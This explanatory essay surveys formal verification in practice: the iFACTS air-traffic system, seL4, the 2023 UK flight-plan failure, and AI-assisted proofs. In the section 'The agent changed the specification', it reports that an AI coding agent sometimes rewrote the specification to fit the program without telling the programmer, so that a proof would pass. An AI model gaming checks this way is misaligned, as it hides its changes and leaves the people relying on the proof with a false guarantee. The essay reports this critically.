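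iFACTS produced 152,927 of these conditions. The tools proved 98.76 percent of them automatically. Engineers supplied extra facts to help the tools prove another 1,701 and reviewed the last 200 by hand. No programmer could add code to the project until all of its conditions had passed.

These proofs show that the software will not crash through errors such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of a table. Almost any program should have this generic property, and stating it requires no knowledge of aircraft. A program that multiplied by the closing speed instead of dividing by it would make wrong predictions, but it could still pass all of these checks.

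The proofs therefore did not use the 4,000 pages of Z. Programmers wrote the code from them, and testers used them to determine the correct results. Barnes and Wallenburg report that developers and testers agreed as a result, and that the team found ambiguities early.

Engineers can also prove things about a Z specification itself, such as that an operation never leaves the data in a forbidden state. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes about 150 such proofs, filling 500 pages, from a smaller British defence project. Barnes and Wallenburg say that their large specifications are often too big for such proofs. They always check the specifications for type errors, such as comparing a height with a flight number, and otherwise rely on people reading them against the requirements.

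The formal Z specification covers the information sent to the screen, but not how the screen presents it. For example, one iFACTS window plots pairs of flights by how close they will come and how soon. If two overlapping labels cause a controller to misread the plot, the software may still have met its specification.

The specification also omits timing. Each operation describes the response to a single message as conditions that must be true afterwards, and standard Z has no notation for how soon they must become true. A program that took an hour to warn of a conflict ten minutes away could satisfy such conditions, so response times need a separate specification.

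Chapman gives figures for size, staff and proof, but none for errors found in service. Praxis said that the code it delivered across its projects averaged less than one error per 10,000 lines. Praxis counted those errors itself, and no other team built the same systems without formal methods for comparison.

### seL4: a proof against the full specification

seL4 is the best-known example of a program proved to be functionally correct, meaning that it does everything its full specification requires. This is a much stronger property than the absence of crashes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Klein (2009) describes the proof as the first of its kind for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

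The team began with an abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation does but not how. They also wrote a prototype in Haskell, turned it into a second, more detailed specification, and then wrote the kernel in C. The proof has two stages. The first shows that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and the second shows that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows.

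| | Lines | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | about 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Kernel in C, with the Haskell prototype | 8,700 of C, 5,700 of Haskell | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof | about 200,000 | about 12 person-years |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years. Most of the time not listed in the table went into reusable tools and proof libraries. Even excluding that work, the proof took about 36 times as long as the first version of the abstract specification.

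That comparison slightly understates the work of specification. seL4 is a third-generation L4 kernel, so its designers already had years of experience of what such a kernel should do. They also kept revising the specification while they worked on the proof, and that time counts as proof effort. Even so, proving took much more labour than specifying, and no plausible adjustment would reverse that.

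The errors were more evenly spread between the specifications and the code. Testing and early use had found 16 in the C code, and the proof then found another 144. Connecting the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the detailed one. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier.

The proof could not reveal rules that were missing from the abstract specification. For example, the 2009 specification allowed the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to choose any program that was ready to run or to leave the processor idle. The C code chooses by priority, which is allowed. But a kernel that always left the processor idle would also have satisfied that part of the specification, just as grounding every flight satisfied the separation rule.

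The seL4 developers therefore still test code they have verified. Some of those tests check whether the kernel does what people expect, which amounts to testing the specification.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

*seL4*, a later summary of the project, reports that the team assumed the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. In Zave and Jackson's terms, these are domain assumptions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C and left out about 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code.

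The team later removed the assumption that the compiler is correct. A compiler translates C into the instructions that the processor runs, and a faulty one could introduce an error that isn't in the C code. The blog microkerneldude describes a further proof that the compiled instructions behave as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler any more. No proof can do the same for the physical hardware, since a proof can only deal with a description of it.

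Most users rely on the phrase "formally verified" without knowing the list of assumptions or having read the specification. In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Mike Dodds, a scientist at the American contract research company Galois, admits that he hasn't read seL4's formal model in detail and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either.

Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats for a proof about an encryption library used by Amazon. Dodds describes how such caveats tend to disappear. The client's engineers receive the full list but give their chief technology officer a simplified result, and the publicity department then announces that the system has no bugs. This can happen without dishonesty, because each person is only trying to explain the result to someone less technical.

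### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Looking for bugs in verified software is a direct way to test whether the gaps matter. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports such a search in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. Their developers had proved that the protocols (the rules for exchanging messages) keep the computers consistent with each other.

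Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others made them return wrong results. But Faria (2017), in a message to a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that the number is misleading by itself. The team had also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and had found none. All 16 bugs were at the boundaries of the verified part: in the specification, the tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

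A bug in the shim layer makes a domain assumption false. For example, the proof might assume that after a restart the program reads back exactly what it saved to disk. If the code that reads the file stops halfway, the protocol starts from the wrong state and its guarantee no longer applies.

A specification can also require too little. Lecture notes from MIT, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, raise the question of whether a system must carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer sends a bank a request to transfer £100, receives no reply because the network lost it, and sends the request again. If the specification only requires that every server agree on the balance, the system can meet it even if every server deducts £200.

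Sixteen bugs are too few to estimate how common such bugs are, and all three systems were research projects. Their developers may have given the shim layer little attention because it was not the focus of their work. Still, the proofs evidently worked, since after a long search the only part without a known bug was the one verified against a precise specification.

### Why PDF resisted

PDF ought to be easier to specify than an operating system, because it is a file format that billions of devices can open and an industry body, the PDF Association, maintains a detailed standard for it. Galois worked on formalising PDF for several years under SafeDocs, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association, created a language called DaeDaLus for describing file formats, and tested its specification on millions of cases.

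Many programs produce faulty PDFs. When a file won't open, people blame the PDF reader, so its makers have a strong reason to accept faulty files and repair them as best they can. Each reader does this slightly differently, so two readers may show different contents for the same file.

Suppose a file lists where each of its parts begins, and one entry is wrong. One program searches the file for the missing part and displays it. Another finds an older version of the same part and displays that. A third does not open the file. If the formal specification rejects the file, it conflicts with two programs that people use every day. If it accepts the file, its author has to choose which version is right, and may have no reason to prefer either.

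This matters because such files are common. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, also by Dodds, says that most files in a large collection are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The finished specification did not describe what real PDF readers do, and it did not settle what they should do because Galois had no accepted basis for declaring one reader right and the others wrong.

Galois could have written a precise specification by following the standard to the letter and rejecting everything else, so Dodds's claim that no precise and coherent specification seems possible is a bit too strong. But Galois could not write a precise specification that the people who make and use PDFs would accept. Better notation would not have helped, because the difficulty was reaching agreement.

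### Difficult or merely expensive

Dodds generalises from PDF to most software. He imagines that aliens will destroy humanity unless it produces a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be expensive, requiring warehouses full of mathematicians, but people know how to do it because they have already built a smaller verified compiler, CompCert. Then the aliens ask for a verified web browser. This task is difficult rather than just expensive, because nobody can say exactly what a web browser is supposed to do, so nobody can begin.

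According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- **Mathematically clean.** An author can write the specification using fairly simple mathematical ideas.
- **Easy to reason about.** People or tools can use it to understand the system.
- **Encapsulated.** There is a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it, and the specification describes what happens there.
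- **Broadly agreed upon.** Designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- **Stable under change.** Small changes to the system leave most of it alone.

Compilers, microkernels, encryption libraries and parsers (programs that read structured input) have all five, and they are also where formal verification has succeeded. Dodds calls them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. For most other systems, clients have something like a two-slide presentation or a 7,000-page requirements document. When Galois reports that the system doesn't match the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When Galois asks whether the system should allow some behaviour, the client often hasn't thought about it.

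If this is right, AI that made proofs easy to write would let people verify every compiler and microkernel, but they would then lack the specifications to go further. In *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) ranks kinds of system from easiest to hardest to specify: encryption algorithms, operating systems, document formats, systems that control physical equipment such as nuclear reactors, and web browsers. Dodds knows of industrial successes only for the first two.

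Dodds drew up the five characteristics after seeing which projects had worked. This weakens the argument, because some of the characteristics may be results of the work rather than reasons it succeeded. A microkernel is encapsulated because its designers spent decades deciding what to leave out of it. Dodds partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that these systems are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. So which systems are difficult to specify and which are only expensive can change as tools improve, although better tools would not have made the PDF readers agree.

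### The objection tested on the numbers

The seL4 and iFACTS specifications give some support to De Millo and colleagues' claim that a specification is of "the same order of magnitude" in length as its program. seL4's abstract specification is a little over half as long as its C code, which is comfortably within that range. The Z specification of iFACTS is about a sixth as long as the code if one counts only declarations and statements, or a thirteenth if one counts every line that isn't blank or a comment. These ratios are rough, because a line of Z and a line of code are not the same unit.

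But they were wrong to think that length would make a specification unusable. At Swanwick, dozens of engineers and some controllers learned to read the specification, and the programmers built a working system from it. It also remained useful as it changed. Barnes and Wallenburg say that it absorbed major changes over more than ten years, and Chapman reports that a team of only three people maintained it. Chapman also found that the number of lines of Z added or modified was a good guide to how much work a change would take.

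De Millo and colleagues were wrong that a real system could never pass verification, as seL4 did, but right that nobody would read the proof. The seL4 team says its 200,000 lines were too many for any one member to keep in mind. A program checks each step, so people don't need to read the proof. They still need to read the specification and the assumptions, and the social process that De Millo and colleagues described seems well suited to that. Their complaint about unread proofs is more worrying when applied to unread specifications, such as the seL4 model that Dodds hasn't studied.

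The seL4 figures also partly support the point about independence. The team changed its abstract specification about 300 times while trying to prove that the kernel complied with it, and many of those changes were for convenience. A team free to edit the specification could remove a real disagreement between it and the code.

Gavran's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) revisits the paper because AI coding has made verification popular again. Aktagon (2026), in a summary of the essay with the same title, assesses each of the old arguments. Aktagon calls the one about independence weak, because a person decides whether to change the program or the specification when they conflict. That answer is fair if the person understands the requirement, but less reassuring if they mainly want the proof to go through.

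Like the 1979 paper, the summary says that the step from informal wishes to a formal text is still unverified and loses information, although newer specification languages let authors try out unusual cases as they write. It also accepts that many working systems are too messy to specify in full, and that reliability depends on review, reuse and layers of defence as well as on proof. Lipton, one of the 1979 authors, has had to defend the paper's tone. His *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) reports that the editor of a collection of classic papers planned to include the paper although a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

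### Where air traffic control falls

iFACTS, which air traffic controllers use every day, has a full specification. Dodds's ranking would put air traffic control beyond the reach of one, since it concerns physical objects and the people who direct them. The specification was possible largely because it covers only a program that receives messages about flights, calculates, and sends information to a display. That program is encapsulated, and most of it is geometry and bookkeeping.

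iFACTS also had something that PDF lacked, a customer with the authority to settle arguments. If two engineers disagreed about what the software should do when a flight leaves its assigned route, NATS could decide, and there was no second iFACTS with millions of users who had grown used to a different answer. An agreed specification may depend less on the kind of software than on whether anyone is in a position to end the disagreement.

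Outside that boundary, the features that make a system specifiable are much harder to find. iFACTS is meant to help controllers keep more aircraft apart with less effort. Whether the 4,000-page specification is sufficient for that depends on what controllers notice, how they divide their attention between the screen and the radio, and whether they come to rely too much on the warnings. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares software to a car. The engine has a simple interface and engineers can state what makes it correct, but there is no formula for a good seat. The iFACTS specification covers the parts that are like the engine, but not how well the system suits its controllers, which is like the seat.

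Domain assumptions would be another obstacle. The ACAS X proofs needed assumptions about only two aircraft at a time. A control centre has to deal with thousands of flights a day, weather, closed runways and shift changes, and assumptions covering all of that would be hard to write and even harder to validate.

Air traffic control software, like a PDF reader, also has to handle some input that others produce. Airlines file flight plans, often with software from many different suppliers, and the designers of a control centre's software must decide what to do with a plan that doesn't quite fit the rules.

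## The 2023 UK flight-plan failure and an attempt to specify the fix with AI

On 28 August 2023, a valid flight plan stopped the software that NATS uses to process flight plans for British air traffic control. The plan was for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross England. The airline had filed it in the standard format, and Eurocontrol, which collects flight plans for most of Europe, had accepted it. NATS investigated the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, also appointed a panel, which reported its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). In 2026 the programmer James Haydon used an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs code with little supervision, to try to specify and prove a correct version of the function that had failed.

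### One route in two forms

An airline files a route as a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Between each pair it gives either the name of a published route or "DCT", for "direct". Eurocontrol converts the plan to a European format called ADEXP, which keeps the filed route and adds a longer list of the waypoints the aircraft will pass. Without speeds and heights, the part of French Bee's filed route that crosses Britain is:

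APSOV DCT SOSIM L15 KEPAD L151 KIDLI UN859 GWC UN859 LGL

The aircraft enters UK airspace at APSOV. GWC is near the south coast of England and LGL is in Normandy, so it leaves UK airspace somewhere between them, on route UN859. The longer list names the waypoints on that stretch:

GWC, GEO09, SITET, ETRAT, DVL, LGL

SITET is the exit point, ETRAT comes just after it, and DVL is Deauville, on the French coast.

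The system that supplies flight data to British controllers is older than ADEXP and can't read it. A program called FPRSA-R therefore finds the UK part of each filed route and passes it on in a form that the older system accepts. NATS has used FPRSA-R, which it bought from the supplier Comsoft, since 2018. As NATS describes the search, the program takes the entry and exit points from the longer list, then looks for them in the filed route:

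| What the program looked for | Where it looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The point of entry to the UK | Longer list | APSOV |
| The point of exit from the UK | Longer list | SITET |
| APSOV | Filed route, from the start | Found |
| SITET | Filed route, from the end | Not there |
| ETRAT, the next point after SITET | Filed route | Not there |
| DVL, the next point after ETRAT | Filed route | Found |

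A filed route doesn't have to name the point where an aircraft leaves a country, so the program correctly tried the next points along. But the DVL in the filed route was Devil's Lake, North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain, so the program had found an exit that came before the entry. If it had skipped that DVL and tried one more point, it would have found LGL and extracted the correct stretch, from APSOV to LGL.

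The panel estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. International standards require such pairs to be far apart, and these two were separated by about 4,000 nautical miles. Distance helps a pilot or controller tell which one is meant, but the program compared only the letters.

The failure required more than two waypoints sharing a code. NATS lists six conditions, and FPRSA-R would have processed the plan normally if any one of them had been absent. The two waypoints had to be outside the UK, one on each side of it, with the second close to the UK exit point. The filed route had to include the first waypoint but neither the second nor the exit point. French Bee had flown from Los Angeles to Paris before without triggering the failure, because the exact route changes from day to day.

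### Why both systems stopped

FPRSA-R could not extract a route that ended before it began. It recorded an error and put itself into maintenance mode to avoid sending controllers wrong data. The backup took over. It had its own hardware, power supply and data feed but ran the same software, so when it received the same plan, it also shut down. Both systems stopped within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival at 08:32.

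Restarting them did not help. The message switch that delivers plans to FPRSA-R keeps each one at the front of a queue until FPRSA-R acknowledges it, and FPRSA-R kept shutting down before it could acknowledge this one. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again. Staff had created a second queue to hold back new messages, so they believed nothing was reaching FPRSA-R. They ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault.

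NATS called Comsoft more than four hours after the failure. Comsoft had supplied both the switch and FPRSA-R, and by its own estimate found a solution within 30 minutes. According to the Civil Aviation Authority panel, each system behaved as its designers intended. The endless loop arose from how the two systems worked together, much like the faults that Zhao and Rozier found in NASA's protocol.

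FPRSA-R processes about 800 plans an hour at busy times, whereas staff can enter about 60 by hand. The older system stores plans for the next four hours, but they go out of date as flights change. NATS therefore limited departures from European airports to as few as 30 flights an hour. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

That day 5,592 flights used UK airspace, about 2,000 fewer than forecast. NATS (2023) said in its preliminary report that airlines had probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights on the Monday alone. The regulator estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, some for days, and the panel put the cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

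### A rule that never reached the code

A rule that made the search ignore any waypoint before the entry to the UK could have prevented the disruption. So could a rule that let FPRSA-R set aside a plan it couldn't process and continue with the next.

NATS had already written the first rule. Formally, it required only that FPRSA-R calculate the UK part of a route from the entry and exit points. The documents for the previous system were not specific enough, so NATS also wrote a detailed guide to the steps, including the condition that would have handled the second DVL. Comsoft based its detailed requirements on the guide, but its programmers left this condition out. Comsoft told the panel that the coding had been more complex than it expected.

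The missing condition therefore resembles the missing "AOA DISAGREE" alert on the 737 MAX, where somebody had written the right rule but the software did not follow it. The rule's status was less clear at NATS, which says that the steps in the guide "were not fully formalised as requirements in their own right". A tester who worked through the formal requirements would have found no separate entry for this condition.

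NATS and Comsoft mostly tested the overall output, using large numbers of past and simulated flight plans. One round in 2021 included more than 400,000 plans. Some had duplicate waypoints, but none met all six conditions. NATS argues that nobody could test every combination and that this one was extremely difficult to predict.

That is true of the combination, but the rule could be tested without predicting it. A tester who knew that the exit must come after the entry could have written a route in which the next waypoint's code appeared before the entry and nowhere after it. The panel expected Comsoft to have tested this function and NATS to have checked it on delivery, and recommended that NATS review its software assurance. NATS's own investigation recommended only that NATS keep using its existing method for developing requirements.

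Formal verification would have been well suited to this fault. The requirement that the exit comes after the entry is short to state, and an attempt to prove it would fail if the search could return an earlier point, however rarely. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without such a failure, so running it for longer was a poor way to find the fault.

### A check that disappeared in 2021

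In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the French Bee plan through the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R in a simulator, and the software kept working. The 2018 version also lacked the condition on the search, but it had a separate check that treated an exit before an entry as invalid, so it sent the plan to staff for manual processing and went on to the next one. In 2021 Comsoft rewrote much of this code to support free route airspace, where aircraft do not have to follow published routes, and the new version omitted the check.

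NATS had not known the check existed, so it could neither tell Comsoft to keep it nor test whether it was still there. The TCAS II pseudocode had the opposite problem because it included details that pilots might not need. In FPRSA-R, the code contained a detail that people needed but the customer had never asked for.

The discovery also weakens NATS's claim in 2023 that it was "certain" nobody had filed such a plan before. NATS inferred this from the fact that the main and backup systems had never both failed. But until 2021 the software would have sent such a plan to staff and kept running, so the lack of failures in those years was no evidence either way. NATS later stated that the earlier versions never received such a plan. Even so, the version that failed had processed fewer than 15 million plans, all of them after the 2021 rewrite.

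### Whether the software should have stopped

The second rule, to set aside one bad plan and carry on, is harder to judge because stopping was a deliberate choice. NATS gave the panel two reasons for stopping. The error prevented the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The software also could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and skipping plans it could not interpret might have left controllers handling aircraft they had no data for. Comsoft added that a later message can amend an earlier one, so losing the first could corrupt what follows.

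The panel still concluded that the design should have isolated the plan, and its case is strong. Staff already corrected the few plans the system rejected in normal operation, and the 2018 version would have sent them this plan too. Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received data that had just stopped the main system. NATS had written in its preliminary report that removing the one message would clearly have been better, although it maintained that the software could not be sure of its data.

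NATS's second reason is still partly valid, because a program that kept setting plans aside could leave controllers short of data without anyone noticing. The rule might be to set aside one plan, raise an alarm, and stop if several more fail within a few minutes. Somebody would have to choose the exact number of failures and the time period, based on how many plans staff can process by hand and how many unknown aircraft a controller can manage.

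Under its licence, NATS's primary purpose is to run a safe system, and its secondary purpose is to allow reasonable levels of traffic. Shutting down met the first but sacrificed the second. A check for input completeness would have found nothing wrong, because "stop and call an engineer" is a response to every plan the software can't process.

The regulator also gave the secondary purpose less attention. It audits only some of NATS's changes, chosen mainly by their risk to safety, and it audited neither the 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite. Its judgement about safety proved correct, but such a process can give little scrutiny to a fault that grounds thousands of flights without endangering them. The panel recommended that the regulator also consider how much traffic would be lost if a system fell back on manual work.

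In September 2023, NATS fixed the first problem by installing a change that keeps the search from going back past the point of entry. The regulator later said it would work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R can keep running when it encounters errors nobody has specified, which would address the second problem.

Another failure, on 8 September 2026, also involved software that disconnected itself to contain an error, though NATS (2026) says it was unrelated to the one in 2023. According to NATS, an old, previously unknown defect corrupted data in the system that receives plans from FPRSA-R. The system at the London control centre then dropped its connection, as designed. Controllers had to coordinate flights by hand, and the disruption delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights. Xinhua's *Software defect blamed for major British air traffic disruption* (2026) reports that the transport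 secretary called the incident "completely unacceptable" and that the regulator was reviewing why nobody had found the defect earlier.

### The agent's first specifications

Shortly after the 2023 failure, *UK air traffic control meltdown* (Haydon, 2023) analysed the fault and proposed a solution. For the later experiment, Haydon wanted to specify that solution in the proof assistant Lean and prove that a program met the specification. The program receives both forms of a flight plan and must return the smallest unbroken stretch of the filed route that contains everything relevant to the UK.

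Haydon described the task in ordinary language and asked the agent to write the specification. One version required, in effect, that every UK waypoint in the longer list also appear in the result. That sounds right, but it fails for a route that crosses the UK twice:

A B C D B C E

Suppose that B and C are in the UK and the other waypoints are not. The aircraft flies over B and C, leaves the UK for D, then comes back over B and C. The correct result is B C D B C, which includes D because the stretch has to be unbroken. The table compares it with other stretches, numbering the positions in the route from 1 to 7:

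| Stretch | Positions | Contains a B and a C | Covers all four UK positions (2, 3, 5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B C | 2–3 | Yes | No |
| C D B | 3–5 | Yes | No |
| B C D B C | 2–6 | Yes | Yes |
| A B C D B C E | 1–7 | Yes | Yes |

The agent's specification accepts all four. Adding "and the result must be as short as possible" would make it reject the correct answer and accept B C. A program that met this specification could leave controllers without any plan for the aircraft's second visit.

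Haydon had given the agent a problem about duplicate names, but the specification it produced could still fail when two waypoints shared a name. The specification treated a waypoint's code as if the code identified a single place on the route, as FPRSA-R had done with DVL.

One remedy is to describe a stretch by the positions of its two ends, such as 2 and 6. Haydon found this correct but unsatisfying, because it is easy to be off by one or to confuse the start with the end. A specification should be easier to check than the program, but this one invites the same mistakes that programmers make.

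Another of the agent's specifications had a logical error that took a long time to find. It required that some waypoint have each of several properties, but not that the same waypoint have all of them. Each part of such a specification looks right when read alone. For example, a specification might require that some waypoint in the filed route have the code DVL and that some waypoint in it be in France. The French Bee route would satisfy both requirements, because it included DVL and also LGL, which is in France, but no waypoint in the filed route both had the code DVL and was in France.

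### The agent changed the specification

When a program and its specification conflicted, or a proof was difficult, the agent sometimes rewrote the specification to match the program without telling Haydon. In one case it copied the program's method for trimming a route into the specification to finish the proof quickly. After Haydon objected, the agent called the result "too implementation-shaped for a clean spec".

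Lean would accept such a proof, but it would show little more than that the program does what it does. De Millo and colleagues had warned of such changes to the specification, and the seL4 team knowingly made some. Haydon advises constant vigilance, which takes up some of the time the agent saves. Keeping the specification in a file the agent can't edit would prevent silent changes, but it wouldn't help if the agent's first version was wrong.

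### The final specification

Haydon made progress after giving up on the agent's versions and restating the problem in algebra. The basic operation joins two routes if the first ends where the second begins. A stretch of a route is then defined by

whole route = before ≫ stretch ≫ after

where ≫ means "followed by". The parts before and after belong to the definition, so the two B C stretches in the looping route are different. The first has only A B before it, while the second has A B C D B. This records where a stretch is without numbering the waypoints.

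The specification first requires the function to combine the two forms of the plan into one route. Removing the extra waypoints from the combined route must give back the filed route, and removing the names of the published routes must give back the longer list. In the French Bee plan, the filed DVL comes between the waypoints DIK and VBI. Each of these appears only once in the longer list, with Devil's Lake between them, so the filed DVL can't be Deauville. Deauville falls on route UN859, between GWC and LGL.

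Next, the function must check that there is only one way to combine the plans. Suppose the filed route is A B C and the longer list is A B X B C. The filed B could match either B in the longer list, so the function returns no route.

Finally, it must return the smallest stretch of the combined route that covers every UK waypoint and every leg that touches the UK. In the looping route, that stretch is B C D B C. In the French Bee plan, it runs from APSOV to LGL, because the leg from GWC to LGL contains the exit point, SITET.

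This specification deals with duplicate codes in general, whereas the 2023 fix removes one way they can make the search go wrong. The specification does not resolve the dispute between NATS and the panel, because the rest of the system must still either set the plan aside or stop when the function returns no route.

### What the agent proved

The program Haydon and the agent wrote lists every way of combining the two plans and checks that the list has exactly one entry. It then removes legs from each end of the combined route until it reaches the UK. To prove the first part correct, the agent had to show that every entry in the list is a valid combination, that the list omits none, and that no entry appears twice. A repeated entry would make the program reject a plan that had only one valid combination.

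Haydon reports that the agent completed these substantial proofs without much difficulty once the algebra was in place. It also proved without help that an ordinary way of storing routes in a computer obeys the algebraic laws. Haydon did not look at some of the routine proofs.

Before the change to algebra, several agents had tried to prove earlier versions, and all had failed. They tended to attempt a whole theorem at once instead of breaking it into smaller steps. They also kept using one standard technique, induction on the way the program stored a route, even when it didn't help. Haydon then deleted that representation and let them use only the algebraic laws, which worked much better. The proofs took little effort only after a person had found a good way to state the problem, and the same change made the specification easier to read.

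Some proofs still took a lot of work for a small benefit. For example, instead of listing every combination, a program could search once from the left and once from the right, and accept the result if both searches agree. This is easy to explain, but proving it requires showing that the searches find the first and last entries of the full list, and that a list without repeats has only one entry if its first and last are the same.

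### An undecided case

Before completing any proof, Haydon found a gap in the 2023 solution. It did not clearly specify what the program should do if a route touches the UK at only one point. Under the final specification, the smallest stretch is that single point, with no legs. Algebra can't determine whether a controller needs a plan for such a flight, because that depends on how air traffic control works.

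The specification defines no result for a route that never touches the UK. Such a route has no UK waypoints, so every stretch of it trivially covers them all, and no single stretch is contained in all the others. This is harmless if Eurocontrol sends NATS only plans that involve the UK, but that is a domain assumption that someone should write down and check.

Haydon concludes that the AI was poor at writing specifications and excellent at routine proofs. The evidence is one programmer's account of one function, with no record of the hours spent on each part and no comparison with another person or model. This cannot show how often AI writes unfaithful specifications, though researchers have measured that on larger sets of problems. Haydon also started with a published investigation of the fault, the flight plan that caused it, and a solution worked out three years earlier, none of which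 the NATS engineers had when they wrote the guide in the 2010s.

The function is also a small part of FPRSA-R, and far smaller than a system such as iFACTS. Haydon's specification assumes that the waypoints and legs touching the UK have already been identified. It does not cover the queue that kept resending the plan or the backup that ran the same software. Even if NATS had installed a proved version of this function, some other unexpected plan could still have stopped both computers within 20 seconds.

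## AI proofs for 123 software libraries: cheap proofs of simple properties

Haydon had to restate the flight-plan problem in algebra before an agent could prove much about it. Agents need far less help to prove a property that almost any program should have. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved such a property for code from 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read an image or unpack a compressed file.

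The motive was security. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so developers need proof that the bugs are gone. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert effort, which few projects could manage.

### From a random test to a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for failures. It can't run a library directly, so someone who knows the library writes a short test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads XML files, the test program might give the bytes to the parser and then release the memory. A library can have several of these test programs, and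 the proof project covered 239 of them.

The test's author doesn't have to list any correct answers. A run fails if the program crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or violates an assertion, which is a condition that a programmer has written into the code and that stops the program when it is false. The author has therefore already supplied most of a formal specification. What remains is to replace "none of the inputs tried so far" with "no input":

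for every input b under 64 MB, the test program exits normally when run on b

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected outcomes of the existing tests as properties of this kind. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer can try about 3 × 10¹¹ inputs in a year, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Good fuzzers improve their odds by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program and varying those, but they can still miss a fault that depends on a coincidence.

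Suppose an image reader multiplies width by height to calculate how much memory it needs, and stores the result in 32 bits. For an image of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels the answer is 2³², one more than the largest number 32 bits can hold, so the stored result is 0. The program reserves no memory and then writes the pixels over whatever is there. A fuzzer finds the bug only if it happens to try a width and height whose product is too large. Anyone trying to prove that the program writes only to memory it has reserved will fail at the multiplication, where the bug is.

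Most of the work in such proofs is devising invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. If a loop copies a name into a space of 100 bytes, a useful invariant is that it has copied at most 100 bytes so far. This is true at the start, when it has copied none, and it stays true if the code checks the count before copying each byte. A large program needs many invariants, and experts used to devise them by hand.

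An AI model can guess at the invariants, because a wrong one only makes the proof fail. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) argued a year earlier in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. People still have to read the theorem, but here it is one sentence that is almost the same for all 239 entry points.

### The conditions on the theorem

The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, rather than the source code that people write. The advantages, according to Keles, are that nobody has to trust the compiler and that one description of the processor works for every programming language, since they all compile to the same kind of instructions.

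That description has to exist in Rocq before any proof can begin. The project used RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. A program also relies on the operating system to supply its input and memory, so the team had to describe how Linux responds to such requests. These descriptions, together with the other conditions that EconoTimes lists, are the domain assumptions. Each leaves something out:

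| Condition | Example of a case outside it |
|---|---|
| Compiled for RISC-V | The same library compiled for an Intel processor |
| One thread | A server that uses the library on several files at once |
| Input under 64 MB | A long video |
| Fixed memory budget | A device with less memory |
| The 239 entry points | An application that calls a function none of the tests use |

The condition in the first row affects the most people, since most laptops and servers have x86 processors, the kind that Intel makes. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an x86 program running under Linux from start to finish. Leip says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more common, and that the project combined AI models with guidance from experts. So dealing with this condition seems to be a matter of more work.

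The last row is harder to remove. Whoever wrote the tests chose which functions to call, and with what settings, based on what a fuzzer could usefully exercise. An application may use the library quite differently.

### The size of the proofs and the bugs found

The proofs contain about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines, which may include abandoned attempts.

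That is about 33 lines of proof for each instruction. The seL4 proof has about 23 for each line of C, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are longer relative to the code they cover, even though they establish much less. But the seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools and proof libraries the team built for it, while EconoTimes reports that the whole new project took a few weeks.

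Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Certain inputs made it write past the end of a block of memory, and attackers can sometimes use this kind of bug to take control of a computer. A fix in the source code helps people on every kind of processor, so the fixes may matter more to most users than the theorems.

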